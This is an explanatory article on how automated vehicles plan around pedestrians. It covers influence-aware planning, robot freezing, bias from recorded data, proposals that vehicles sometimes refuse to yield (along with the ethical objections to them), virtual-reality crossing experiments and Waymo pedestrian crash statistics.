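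The outcome also depended on a second, lower threshold, below which drivers in the model consider returning to their preferred speed. This threshold also affects how much a new plan must reduce the risk. When the researchers raised it from 20 to 30 per cent for the cautious driver, that driver made new plans more often and, to the researchers' surprise, merged first.

Game theory can account for communication, contrary to what the paper says, since economists have studied signalling games for decades. The paper's more useful idea is that people stick with a plan until it feels too risky. The simulated drivers kept a gap without being instructed to. In a run where they would have merged 0.2 metres apart, the leading driver sped up slightly, and the distance from the front of one car to the front of the other grew to 6.4 metres. Human drivers at three Dutch merges averaged between 12.6 and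 36.1 metres by the same measure. The researchers did not fit the model to human behaviour, and its drivers see each other's position and speed perfectly. A pedestrian sees less accurately and can stop or step back almost at once.

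## How should a vehicle plan when its own move changes what the pedestrian does?

A forecast of what a pedestrian will do can go out of date as soon as the vehicle acts on it. Early planning software mostly ignored this. It forecast everyone else's movements, treated the forecasts as fixed, and then looked for the vehicle's best path. Engineers call this *predict-then-plan*. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every study of robots moving among people before 2010 used it.

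An *influence-aware* planner makes a separate forecast for each action that the vehicle could take. Write a for the vehicle's action, r for the pedestrian's response, and C(a, r) for what the combination costs the vehicle. The two designs then choose a to minimise different sums:

predict-then-plan: Σ P(r) × C(a, r)

influence-aware: Σ P(r | a) × C(a, r)

P(r | a) is a *conditional prediction*, a forecast of what another road user will do if the vehicle takes action a.

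### Three ways to approach a kerb

In an invented example, a pedestrian is waiting at an unmarked crossing, and the vehicle can hold its speed, slow slightly or brake early. Holding speed causes no delay unless the pedestrian steps out, in which case the emergency stop and the danger together count as a 20-second delay. Slowing slightly delays the vehicle by 2 seconds, and braking early delays it by 4. Either adds another 6 seconds if the pedestrian hesitates, because each party then waits for the other.

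| Action | Cost if the chance of stepping out is always 50% | Chance of stepping out, given the action | Cost with that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 10 | 10% | 2 |
| Slow slightly | 5 | 50% | 5 |
| Brake early | 7 | 95% | 4.3 |

If the vehicle uses a fixed forecast, which assumes the pedestrian will do the same thing whatever the vehicle does, it slows slightly. If it uses a conditional forecast, which predicts how the pedestrian will respond to each possible move, it holds its speed, because few people step out in front of a vehicle that isn't slowing. Slowing slightly is then the worst choice because it leaves the pedestrian unsure.

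A predict-then-plan vehicle might never detect its mistake, because it would slow slightly every time and half of the pedestrians would step out, matching its forecast of 50 per cent.

The influence-aware choice, holding speed, is better only if the person is unlikely to step out anyway, however. Its expected penalty is 20 × p seconds, where p is the chance that the person steps out, and the penalty for braking early is 4.3 seconds, so holding speed is worse once p exceeds 21.5 per cent. The choice also depends on how heavily the designers weight the danger. If somebody stepping out counted as more than 43 seconds, early braking would be better even if p were only 10 per cent. The Chicken example counted a crash as 100.

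### Why a cautious planner freezes

Predict-then-plan can also bring a vehicle to a complete stop. Suppose the software expects pedestrians to keep walking as they are, but its estimate of each one's sideways speed has a typical error of 0.3 metres per second. Five seconds ahead, the typical error in position is 1.5 metres, and the band that contains the person with 95 per cent probability is about 6 metres wide. A few such bands cover a street. The planner finds no path it counts as safe, so it stops, which roboticists call *freezing*. (Some authors also use the word for a vehicle held up by pedestrians who have learned that it will always yield.)

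Several groups tried to solve the problem with more accurate forecasts. Trautman and Krause (2010) argued in *Unfreezing the Robot* that the planners' problem was the lack of any model of cooperation, and that the individual forecasts and their uncertainty had little to do with it. Suppose pedestrians cross in a steady stream, two seconds apart, and a vehicle needs a gap of four seconds. Even if the vehicle knew exactly how they would walk while it stayed put, it would never find a gap. If it edged forward, somebody would probably pause.

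In a doctoral thesis, Trautman tested this idea with 488 runs of a robot in a crowded canteen at the California Institute of Technology. The cooperative planner jointly forecast everyone's movements, including the robot's. It gave low probability to futures in which any two came too close, so the predicted paths bent around each other, and the robot followed its own part of the forecast. At about one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. With a planner that ignored cooperation, the robot behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one of those runs, it hit a wall while trying to make way for people who were passing between each other without trouble.

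People may make room for a canteen robot more readily than for a car, and a robot that misjudges their cooperation does much less damage than a car would. *Frozone* (2020) instead aims to reduce freezing without assuming any cooperation, in crowds of up to one person per square metre, but notes that freezing is hard to avoid completely in denser crowds unless people cooperate.

### Planning around the other's best reply

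Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built influence directly into the vehicle's plan. They assumed that a human driver chooses roughly the best reply to whatever the automated vehicle does. To find out what "best" means to a driver, they used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from recorded driving to a reward that would explain it. Let R_H be the human's reward, R_V the vehicle's, and h and v their planned movements. The method solves one optimisation inside another:

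h*(v) = the h that maximises R_H(v, h)

chosen plan = the v that maximises R_V(v, h*(v))

The computer takes a candidate plan for the vehicle, works out the human's best response, scores how good the result is for the vehicle, then adjusts the plan and repeats. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview of this work, describes it as a leader-follower game with the vehicle as the leader.

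The resulting cars merged in front of a human driver to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that the human would go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres. In a user study, the cars changed people's behaviour in the intended ways.

The method assumes that the human can see the vehicle's whole plan, and it predicts a single best response, although real people vary. It is also slow. In the simulations of *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021), nested optimisation took about four times as long as planning around a simple fixed forecast. To reduce computation, *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) let each automated car account for its influence on only one human driver and treated everyone else's actions as fixed.

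A full dynamic game would let each side respond to the other throughout, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the scene. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) reduces the computation by using a simplified game for the longer period and detailed control only for the next moments. It argues that human drivers don't think through the detailed physics several seconds ahead either.

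More recent planners often predict the human's response with a trained network instead of an optimisation. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) trains one to answer questions of the form "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" *INTERACT* (2026) uses SMART, a network that generates traffic much as a language model generates text, predicting each road user's next small movement from the scene so far. For all candidate paths in parallel, the software replaces the vehicle's predicted movements with those of the candidate, and the network generates the rest of the scene.

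The plan and the forecast depend on each other, so the planner can't start with the right forecast. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) deals with this by sampling many possible plans, simulating how others would react to each, and using the results to improve the plan.

### Why recordings can mislead

These networks learn from recorded traffic. A recording shows which responses accompanied an action, and these may differ from the responses the action would cause.

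Suppose half of all pedestrians are impatient and half are patient. If a vehicle holds its speed, 45 per cent of the impatient pedestrians and 5 per cent of the patient ones step out. Human drivers can often tell the two groups apart by some sign that the recording doesn't capture, so they hold speed for 10 per cent of the impatient pedestrians and 70 per cent of the patient ones.

| | Impatient | Patient | Total |
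|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded encounters | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Driver held speed | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Pedestrian stepped out anyway | 45 | 35 | 80 |

In the recordings, people stepped out in 80 of the 800 encounters in which the driver held speed, or 10 per cent. If a vehicle that can't detect the sign held its speed for everybody, 500 of 2,000 people would step out, or 25 per cent. The vehicle should brake early when the figure is above 21.5 per cent, so a planner that used the 10 per cent figure from the recordings would wrongly hold speed.

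Statisticians write the effect of choosing an action as do(a), to distinguish it from having observed the action:

P(steps out | hold) = Σ P(steps out | hold, type) × P(type | hold)

P(steps out | do(hold)) = Σ P(steps out | hold, type) × P(type)

*Shaking the foundations* (2021) explains the error that results from confusing the two. Software that uses the first formula treats its own decision to hold speed as evidence that the pedestrian is patient, even though that decision did not make the pedestrian patient.

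According to *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), the two probabilities coincide if the model takes in the full situation and nothing unobserved affects both the action and the outcome. Recordings made by an automated vehicle should come closer to meeting these conditions than recordings of human drivers, because engineers can store everything the software used to decide. The recordings must also include enough examples of each action in each situation. If the vehicle always brakes for people who look impatient, its recordings can't show what those people would do if it didn't brake.

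*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes networks that receive the vehicle's actual future path during training and its candidate paths during use. In the training recordings, usually nobody stepped out in front of a driver who held speed for the next five seconds. If somebody had, the driver would have braked, and the recording would show a different path. The network can therefore learn that holding speed goes with an empty road, and make an aggressive plan look safe.

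Simulating the scene one step at a time avoids this leak of future information. In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025), each simulated driver chooses an action from what they can observe at that moment, while the automated vehicle follows its given plan. The overwriting in *INTERACT* works similarly. The paper calls this "exact conditioning", but the vehicle's later movements don't alter the probabilities of what others did earlier, so it is closer to an intervention, which is what a planner needs. This approach doesn't remove the bias caused by cues that human drivers saw but the recording missed.

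### From influence to intimidation

In the three-action example, the vehicle holds its speed because this keeps pedestrians on the kerb. A planner that accounts for this effect but counts only the vehicle's delay will frighten people out of the way whenever that saves time. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) criticises the approach of Sadigh and colleagues for maximising only the vehicle's reward, when human drivers often slow down to let others in. The paper's own planner maximises a reward that combines both drivers' interests.

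This courtesy term changes the answer in the example. Suppose the pedestrian loses 4 seconds by waiting for the vehicle to pass, 20 seconds by stepping out in front of a vehicle that holds its speed, and 6 seconds by hesitating in front of one that slows.

| Action | Vehicle's cost | Pedestrian's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 2 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| Slow slightly | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Brake early | 4.3 | 0.3 | 4.6 |

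Early braking now has the lowest total. It remains the best choice as long as the vehicle weights each second of the pedestrian's time at least 44 per cent as heavily as a second of its own. The designers choose that weight, and with a lower one the vehicle would still hold its speed.

A right-of-way constraint is firmer. Where pedestrians have priority, the software could rule out holding speed while somebody is waiting to cross. The influence-aware planner would then brake early, at a cost of 4.3, while the planner with the fixed forecast would still only slow slightly. Accounting for how pedestrians respond would then lead to more considerate driving. But the constraint doesn't help at crossings where pedestrians have no priority, which is where the parties have most to negotiate.

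The planner could also allow for uncertainty in its model of the pedestrian. Suppose one person in five hasn't noticed the vehicle and steps out 90 per cent of the time, whatever the vehicle does. If the vehicle holds its speed, the chance that someone steps out rises from 10 to 26 per cent, and the penalty rises from 2 to 5.2. Early braking, with a penalty of 4.36, becomes the best choice. This seems the most persuasive reply, since intimidation works only on people who are paying attention. The planner still needs a realistic estimate of how many people aren't, and designers may prefer branching plans or worst-case bounds.

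### A predictive controller at a simulated kerb

In *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making*, Varga, Brand and colleagues (2025) tested an influence-aware vehicle with real people. They used *model predictive control*, in which the software predicts the next few seconds, finds the accelerations with the lowest total penalty, applies the first and starts again. The software penalizes discomfort, departing from the desired speed and getting close to the pedestrian.

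The prediction includes a simple model of how the pedestrian responds:

walking speed = normal speed / (1 + e^(c − m))

Here m is the vehicle's time to arrival minus the time the pedestrian needs to reach the vehicle's path, and a larger c describes a more cautious person. In the crossing from the first section, the vehicle is 36 metres away at 8 metres per second. If the pedestrian needs 1.25 seconds to reach the middle of the lane, m is 3.25 seconds. With c at 3 and a normal walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, the model predicts that the pedestrian will walk at 0.79 metres per second. If the vehicle were travelling at 6 metres per second, the predicted walking speed would be 1.19 metres per second. The controller can therefore predict that slowing down will get the pedestrian across sooner.

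The controller also receives a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the person intends to cross. Until they enter the crossing zone, it multiplies both the weight on safety and the minimum distance by this number. If the person stands still, it gradually lowers the number, so that the two don't wait for each other for ever:

intention after t seconds = initial intention × 0.9^(K × t)

With K at 1, an intention of 1 falls to 0.35 after ten seconds, and the vehicle becomes more likely to move. Scaling the required distance by intention is risky because, if the software wrongly sets the intention to zero, the required distance from a person at the kerb also falls to zero.

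Twenty-five people took part in a room with a street projected on one wall. They wore trackers and signalled their intention with a joystick, so the software did not have to recognise it. Each person was tested with the predictive controller, a simpler one that followed rules about position, speed and intention, and a cautious one that stopped for anybody near the road and waited for a set time. The researchers measured encounters in which they had asked participants to hesitate before crossing or before letting the vehicle go.

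| Controller | Average time, delayed crossing | Average time, pedestrian lets the vehicle go | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 28.5 s | 29.7 s | 5 |
| Rule-based | 18.9 s | 16.1 s | 14 |
| Predictive | 27.5 s | 17.2 s | 5 |

Varga and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in completion time between the simple rules and the predictive controller, and most people preferred the simple rules. In the delayed crossings, the predictive controller's average time was barely better than the cautious controller's because a few encounters took extremely long. When a pedestrian hesitated halfway across, the vehicle kept changing its speed in response. This can prolong the uncertainty the controller is meant to resolve, because the pedestrian is also reacting to the vehicle.

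Average time-to-collision fell from about 42 seconds with the cautious controller to about 8 with the other two, but much of this apparent loss of safety comes from how the researchers calculated the measure. They treated a stationary vehicle as moving at 0.05 metres per second, so one standing 2 metres from the pedestrian scored 40 seconds. The time the other two controllers saved also depends partly on how long the researchers had set the cautious one to wait.

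Varga and colleagues suggest that prediction will be more useful in complicated scenes. This is plausible, but their experiment had only one vehicle and one pedestrian. Some participants were also unsure whether the vehicle had detected them, and better planning can't fix that unless the vehicle's movement shows that it has.

### Learning about the pedestrian while driving

A vehicle doesn't have to settle on one model of the pedestrian before it moves. It can plan over its beliefs, taking into account that what it sees next will change them. Suppose again that one person in five hasn't noticed the vehicle, and that easing off for a moment costs 1 second but reveals whether this person has. The vehicle can then hold speed for those who have noticed it, at a cost of 2, and slow slightly for those who haven't, at a cost of 2.6:

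1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 2.6 = 3.12

Without this information, the best it could do was 4.36.

In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues extended their method in this direction by rewarding the vehicle for reducing its uncertainty about the human driver. The vehicle learned to inch forward at a junction to see how the driver would react, which worked much better than passive observation. A pedestrian, however, could feel threatened by the same move.

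In *Dynamic Game-Theoretical Decision-Making Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction with Human Bounded Rationality*, Dang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) have the vehicle estimate two hidden properties of a pedestrian. The first is their level in level-k reasoning, from 0 to 2, where a level-0 pedestrian treats the vehicle as a stationary obstacle. The second is their rationality, λ, which measures how reliably they choose the better action, as in the exponential rule for dual accumulation. The vehicle updates its belief about the level with Bayes' rule. For example, it might start with a 30 per cent chance that the pedestrian is level 0 and a 70 per cent chance that they are level 1. If level-0 pedestrians step out with probability 0.9 and level-1 pedestrians with probability 0.1, seeing the pedestrian step into the road raises the chance of level 0 to 79 per cent.

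A surprising action also lowers the estimate of λ. Suppose waiting is worth 0 to a pedestrian and stepping out is worth −0.2. The pedestrian steps out 12 per cent of the time if λ is 10 and 45 per cent of the time if λ is 1. A less rational pedestrian is thus nearly four times as likely to step out, so seeing a step suggests a lower λ. The vehicle chooses its acceleration using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the encounter.

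In one simulation, the vehicle was 34 metres away and travelling at 9.3 metres per second. It estimated that the pedestrian was at level 1 and likely to wait, so it slowed only slightly. Dang and colleagues had programmed this pedestrian to cross anyway. Once the pedestrian moved, the vehicle revised the level to 0, lowered its estimate of the pedestrian's rationality, and braked at about 3 metres per second squared.

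The researchers took 100 starting situations from an earlier virtual-reality experiment with human drivers and simulated each one 100 times. The vehicle yielded in 75 per cent of encounters, compared with 51 per cent for the human drivers, yet its average speed was slightly higher (9.60 metres per second against 9.47) and its peak acceleration and braking were lower. It hit the pedestrian in 0.15 per cent of the simulations, which would mean about one collision a month for a vehicle with 20 such encounters a day.

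The simulated pedestrians also followed the same kind of model that the vehicle used to interpret them, so real people would be a harder test. A person who steps out at 34 metres may be irrational, in a hurry or looking at a phone, and a few seconds of movement aren't enough to reliably tell which. The difference may not matter if the vehicle should brake in every case.

In *Social-Aware Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Coupled Decision-Making and Behavior Planning*, Dang (2026) varied the vehicle's initial estimate of λ. Starting at 1 instead of 10 raised the collision rate to 2.76 per cent, and starting at 100 lowered it to 0.08 per cent. Dang kept the value of 10 because a vehicle that starts with too high an estimate of a pedestrian's rationality may adapt poorly to real people. The starting value matters because encounters are short. Each decision took nearly 0.8 seconds on an ordinary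 processor, during which a vehicle at 9.3 metres per second travels more than 7 metres. In a five-second approach, the vehicle can update its estimate only about six times.

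## What happens once pedestrians learn how the vehicle behaves?

An automated vehicle has only a few seconds to infer how a pedestrian reasons, but pedestrians can learn how it behaves over a much longer time. Someone who lives on a robotaxi route may meet several of these vehicles every day, and if the whole fleet runs the same software, what they learn from one vehicle applies to the rest.

If pedestrians learn that the vehicle always stops, they can start going first whether or not they have the right of way. This *exploitation of yielding* can happen even when the vehicle's forecasts are perfect, so it is a different problem from an over-cautious planner freezing.

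### Millard-Ball's argument

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used the game of chicken to work out where this could lead. On today's streets, pedestrians usually let cars go first, even where the law gives pedestrians priority. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, explains that they have far more to lose from a collision, and that too many drivers are drunk or inattentive for most people to take the chance. Automated vehicles would change this in four steps:

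1. The vehicle reliably stops for anyone in its way.
2. Pedestrians know that it will.
3. They therefore cross whenever it suits them.
4. Automated vehicles become slow in busy districts, and people walk, cycle or drive themselves instead.

Manufacturers have a commercial reason to make the first premise true. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in the Canadian magazine Maclean's, points out that Volvo and Google promised to accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles, which gives them every reason to avoid hitting a pedestrian. The third premise follows from the Chicken example, in which crossing is the pedestrian's better choice once the chance that the vehicle will go falls below 4 per cent.

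### Where the argument can fail

No vehicle can stop instantly, and Millard-Ball's argument assumes enough room to brake. Camara and Fox make this condition more precise in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*. When the vehicle is very close, neither party can prevent a collision. When it is far away, the pedestrian can get clear without its help. In between lies what they call the *trust zone*, where the pedestrian is safe only if the vehicle brakes. For a vehicle with speed v, reaction time t and braking b, and a pedestrian who needs T seconds to get clear, the zone runs

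from v × t + v² / (2 × b) to v × T

In the crossing from the first section, v is 8 metres per second and T is 2.5 seconds. If the vehicle reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the trust zone runs from about 9 to 20 metres. At 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres an hour), it runs from 21 to 35 metres. A pedestrian used to stepping out 15 metres in front of slow vehicles would therefore be in serious danger from a faster one.

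The vehicle may also detect a person without recognising them as a pedestrian, as Uber's test vehicle did in Tempe. Such failures, if rare, may have little effect on how pedestrians behave, because pedestrians respond to the risk they perceive. Someone who meets a few vehicles a day is unlikely to notice a failure that happens once in a million encounters.

The second premise requires people to know which vehicles are automated. If they can't tell, and one human driver in ten wouldn't stop for somebody who stepped out, the chance that an approaching vehicle won't stop is below 4 per cent only when more than 60 per cent of the traffic is automated. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) reports that some companies tested unmarked vehicles to avoid bullying by other road users. Marking a vehicle as automated seems to have some effect. In the simulated crossings of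 *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), slightly more people crossed in front of vehicles that weren't yielding when a flashing icon identified the vehicles as automated.

The law also gives people a reason not to cross when they could. If crossing saves 4 seconds and a fine is as unwelcome as losing an hour, a one-in-900 chance of a fine cancels the gain. So even rare enforcement can work if people notice it, though it won't deter pedestrians who are crossing legally. Courtesy may also hold some people back, especially if they can see a passenger waiting in the vehicle.

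The last premise is the most speculative. An automated vehicle can take another route, and a passenger who is reading or working may mind a delay less than a driver would. How much traffic slows also depends on how many people are waiting to cross. One pedestrian who exploits a vehicle delays it by a few seconds, but a steady stream of them outside a station could hold it up for minutes.

### Should a vehicle sometimes refuse to stop?

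One proposed remedy is to design the vehicle so that it occasionally doesn't yield. Pedestrians then can't be sure of going first, and most of them will let it pass at least some of the time. Camara and Fox call this a credible threat. In their model, the chance of a collision can be very small.

However, small chances add up across a fleet. If pedestrians consider a crash as bad as losing a million seconds, the vehicle must be designed to not yield in four of every million encounters to deter them from stepping out. A fleet designed this way would hit about four people a day if a million stepped out in front of it daily.

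Human drivers already pose a threat like this, but nobody chose the rate at which they fail to stop. Camara and Fox warn that a death caused by a deliberate programming decision might count as premeditated, and therefore as murder rather than manslaughter. They also note that engineers have almost never built a civilian system to deliberately harm members of the public, even if many others would benefit. The Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, considered their model in its work on automated vehicles.

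Yoo and Slavkovik, in *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*, spread the threat across the fleet instead. Some of their vehicles put people outside first and yield. Others put their passengers first and keep going, and pedestrians can't tell the two kinds apart. Let c be the pedestrian's payoff when the vehicle yields, e the payoff for waiting and a the payoff for a collision. Stepping out is worthwhile only if the share of yielding vehicles is at least

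(e − a) / (c − a)

With the numbers from the Chicken example (c = 0, e = −4, a = −100), the threshold is 96 per cent, so one assertive vehicle in 20 would be enough to keep pedestrians on the kerb. This is equivalent to the earlier 4 per cent threshold, but pedestrians are now uncertain about which vehicle is coming rather than what a given vehicle will do.

The ethical objection remains. The assertive vehicles keep going only because their payoff in the model is −0.1 for a collision and −0.2 for stopping, so somebody would have to build a vehicle programmed to treat hitting a person as better than being delayed. Above the threshold, the model also has an equilibrium in which pedestrians step out and the assertive vehicles don't stop, so up to 4 per cent of those encounters would end in a collision. Yoo and Slavkovik hope that manufacturers will advertise their vehicles' ethical principles.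 But if each manufacturer followed one principle, pedestrians could tell from a vehicle's make whether it would stop, and step in front of those that would.

### Discomfort instead of danger

Camara and Fox don't want vehicles to hit people either. They propose the milder penalty mentioned earlier, in which a vehicle makes someone who pushes in front of it uncomfortable by coming close without touching them.

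Camara and Fox draw on *proxemics*, the study of how much space people like to keep around themselves. The anthropologist Edward Hall divided this space into an intimate zone of up to 0.45 metres, a personal zone of up to 1.2 metres, a social zone of up to 3.6 metres and a public zone beyond that. The trust zone that Camara and Fox calculated for a vehicle moving at walking speed matched the size of Hall's social zone to within 4 per cent. They take this to suggest that people's sense of personal space reflects how much they have to rely on others not to run into them.

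The vehicle must impose a milder penalty more often. If a pedestrian would accept an 8-second delay to avoid the discomfort, the vehicle must cause that discomfort in at least half of the encounters to offset a 4-second wait. If the pedestrian would accept only a 3-second delay, the value that best fitted the volunteers in Soni and Fox's experiment, the discomfort doesn't offset the wait even if the vehicle causes it every time.

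Speed is also a difficulty, because a vehicle moving at 8 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in 0.15 seconds, which leaves no margin for error when it enters someone's personal zone. The idea seems suited to delivery robots and vehicles at walking pace, but not to ordinary streets. Pedestrians may also get used to a vehicle coming close once they learn that it always stops.

The vehicle also can't reliably distinguish someone who is exploiting it from someone who walks slowly or hasn't noticed it, so it would frighten them all. Camara and Fox list other mild penalties under discussion, including sounding the horn and spraying water. They say it is unclear whether even small deliberate harms are legal. Their closest comparison is a widely criticized Facebook experiment that made some users sad by showing them negative news without their consent.

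### Fences, fines or streets for walking

Cities can also respond without changing the vehicles. Millard-Ball describes two opposite policies. A city that wants to keep traffic moving could remove crossings, put up fences along the pavement and fine more people for crossing illegally. Another city could redesign its central streets around people on foot and have automated vehicles drop their passengers at the edge of the district.

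*How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles*, an article in Scientific American, adds that under the first policy the law would probably hold pedestrians who broke the rules mostly liable for collisions. It also describes a third outcome, in which people keep driving themselves because pedestrians still give way to human drivers, whom they can't rely on to stop. Drivers would then benefit from being unpredictable, at pedestrians' expense.

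Whether exploitation is a problem depends partly on whose time one counts. A pedestrian who crosses straight away avoids a wait, and at a zebra crossing they have priority, although drivers often don't give way. *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival* (Schwartz and Gronier, 2025) describes an observational study in which 34 per cent of vehicles failed to give way at a zebra crossing without lights. Pedestrians who learn that an automated vehicle always stops there aren't exploiting it, because the vehicle is doing what the law requires.

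Restraining pedestrians is easier to justify on roads that carry buses and ambulances, which would otherwise have to wait behind vehicles that had stopped for pedestrians. Fences protect that traffic, but they also inconvenience people who never step out in front of vehicles. On a shopping street, it seems better to accept that pedestrians go first.

### What the experiments found

Şahin and colleagues tested what people do once they have learned that automated vehicles yield. They told 36 people that automated vehicles would always stop for them and that human drivers might not. The participants then played a virtual-reality game in which they earned points by delivering pizza across a road. In each round, a gap of about 3 seconds opened in the traffic ahead of either an automated or a human-driven vehicle. The participant could cross through the gap or wait until all the vehicles had passed.

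On average, people crossed 73 per cent of the time when the next vehicle was automated and 26 per cent when a human was driving. In a second analysis, the researchers included only those human-driven cars that would stop if the participant signalled to the driver, and the two rates were nearly equal (71 per cent against 72). Participants seem to have responded to the risk of being hit rather than to automation itself. This supports the third premise, but the game offered points and money for hurrying, and any deaths were virtual. Courtesy did little to restrain the participants, although a questionnaire classed 32 of the 36 as prosocial, meaning they generally cared about other people's outcomes.

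Whether participants crossed depended heavily on who else was on the street. They crossed 38 per cent of the time when alone. When a virtual police officer was present, this fell to 16 per cent, although the officer penalised people in only half of the relevant rounds. When another pedestrian walked out and stopped the traffic, it rose above 70 per cent. A mother and child waiting at the kerb made no difference. If people behave the same way on real streets, exploitation could spread quickly once a few people start, because everyone behind them can cross at no extra risk.

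People who haven't learned to rely on automated vehicles can be more cautious around them. In *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* (2020), people waited longer to cross when traffic included automated vehicles, especially if they were over 50 or the traffic was dense. According to Şahin and colleagues, though, some teenagers in that study noticed that the vehicles reacted to them and stepped back and forth to play with the vehicles. In *Gentlemen on the Road* (2020), some participants were more cautious because they couldn't see a driver, while others said they took more risks, such as crossing without looking.

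There is little direct evidence on learning. In *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020), 17 people completed the experiment twice and showed no significant change in how they crossed. Participants who had previously ridden in an automated vehicle took more risks, but people who choose such rides may already be bolder. In *How Do Pedestrians' Perception Change toward Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), participants reported more trust in the vehicles on a questionnaire after a single virtual-reality session. This increase in reported trust may or may not affect how they cross a street.

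These sessions are too short to reproduce weeks of sharing streets with a fleet. Many experiments also keep participants from learning to predict the vehicle. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) found that in 22 of 31 studies the vehicle might yield or drive on. Researchers have good reason to vary the vehicle's behavior, since participants who expect every car to stop may step out without thinking. But most of the results therefore describe people who are still unsure what the vehicle will do.

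### What has happened on real streets

Reports of people obstructing automated vehicles go back years. Şahin and colleagues cite news stories about incidents ranging from rude gestures to somebody pointing a gun. They also cite a field study in which people deliberately stepped in front of a car that appeared to have no driver. These reports show that such behavior occurs, but not how often, or whether it becomes more common as people get used to the vehicles.

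A better measurement might include what pedestrians wait for before crossing, as in the study of human drivers that Schwartz and Gronier describe. Besides recording which vehicles gave way, the observers found that 46 per cent of pedestrians waited for vehicles to stop, 18 per cent waited for them to slow down, and only 2 per cent crossed without waiting for any reaction. If exploitation is growing, the share who cross without waiting should rise year by year at crossings with many robotaxis, and faster than at similar crossings without them.

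Waymo has changed how its vehicles drive. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, as saying that the company had been trying to make its vehicles "confidently assertive". Ludwick called this necessary for expanding in San Francisco, because vehicles that are too passive disrupt traffic. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it. The company itself described the policy, but the evidence of its effects is a handful of anecdotes. Ludwick also didn't say that pedestrians had been exploiting the vehicles, which may simply have been too slow for busy streets.

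Crash data are much better. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. They were involved in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, regardless of fault. Human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance, so Waymo's rate was 93 per cent lower. Because there were so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 84 to 97 per cent.

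The comparison group is all human drivers in those areas, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo took these drivers' crashes from police reports, adjusted for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports, and gave more weight to the districts where its own vehicles drive most. The 32 per cent is a national figure and may be wrong for these cities, but only a very large error could explain the difference.

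Earlier data releases allow a rough comparison over time. The figures to December 2025 cover 170.7 million miles, according to a news article (Chowdhry, 2026). Waymo (2026) then extended them to March 2026.

| Data up to | Driverless miles | Fewer pedestrian injury crashes than expected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 62 | 92% |
| March 2026 | Over 220 million | 76 | 93% |
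| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 87 | 93% |

The differences between these releases imply that Waymo's vehicles had about two pedestrian injury crashes in the first half of 2026, when human drivers would have had about 26. Assertive driving hasn't visibly increased these crashes, but two are too few to rule out a doubling of Waymo's own earlier rate, and the driving style had already begun to change before the end of 2025.

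*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It finds 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. For all crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police, Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower overall but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

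These figures count crashes per mile driven, so they don't measure exploitation. If twice as many people stepped out in front of the vehicles and the vehicles stopped every time, journeys would take longer but the crash rate would stay the same. To detect exploitation, researchers would need to know how often people step out and how much time the vehicles lose.

### Why a trained model goes out of date

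Suppose a pedestrian starts out believing that an automated vehicle will yield 60 per cent of the time, and updates this belief after each encounter:

new belief = 0.9 × old belief + 0.1 × outcome

The outcome is 1 if the vehicle yields and 0 if it doesn't. If every vehicle yields, the belief reaches 86 per cent after 10 encounters and passes 96 per cent after 22, when stepping out becomes the better choice in the Chicken example. If the next vehicle drives on, the belief falls back to 86 per cent, and it takes another 12 yielding vehicles to bring it back above 96 per cent.

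A model trained on recordings of early encounters describes how pedestrians behaved before they learned how the vehicle behaves. In the earlier example with three ways to approach a kerb, the planner held its speed because its model predicted that only 10 per cent of people would step out, well below the 21.5 per cent at which braking early becomes better. If experience with the fleet raises the real figure to 30 per cent, the true penalty for holding speed is 6 seconds, but a planner using the old model still calculates 2 seconds.

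Economists call this the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships found in past data can stop holding when a policy changes, because people adjust to the new policy. More recordings of the old behaviour would only give a more precise estimate of the outdated figure.

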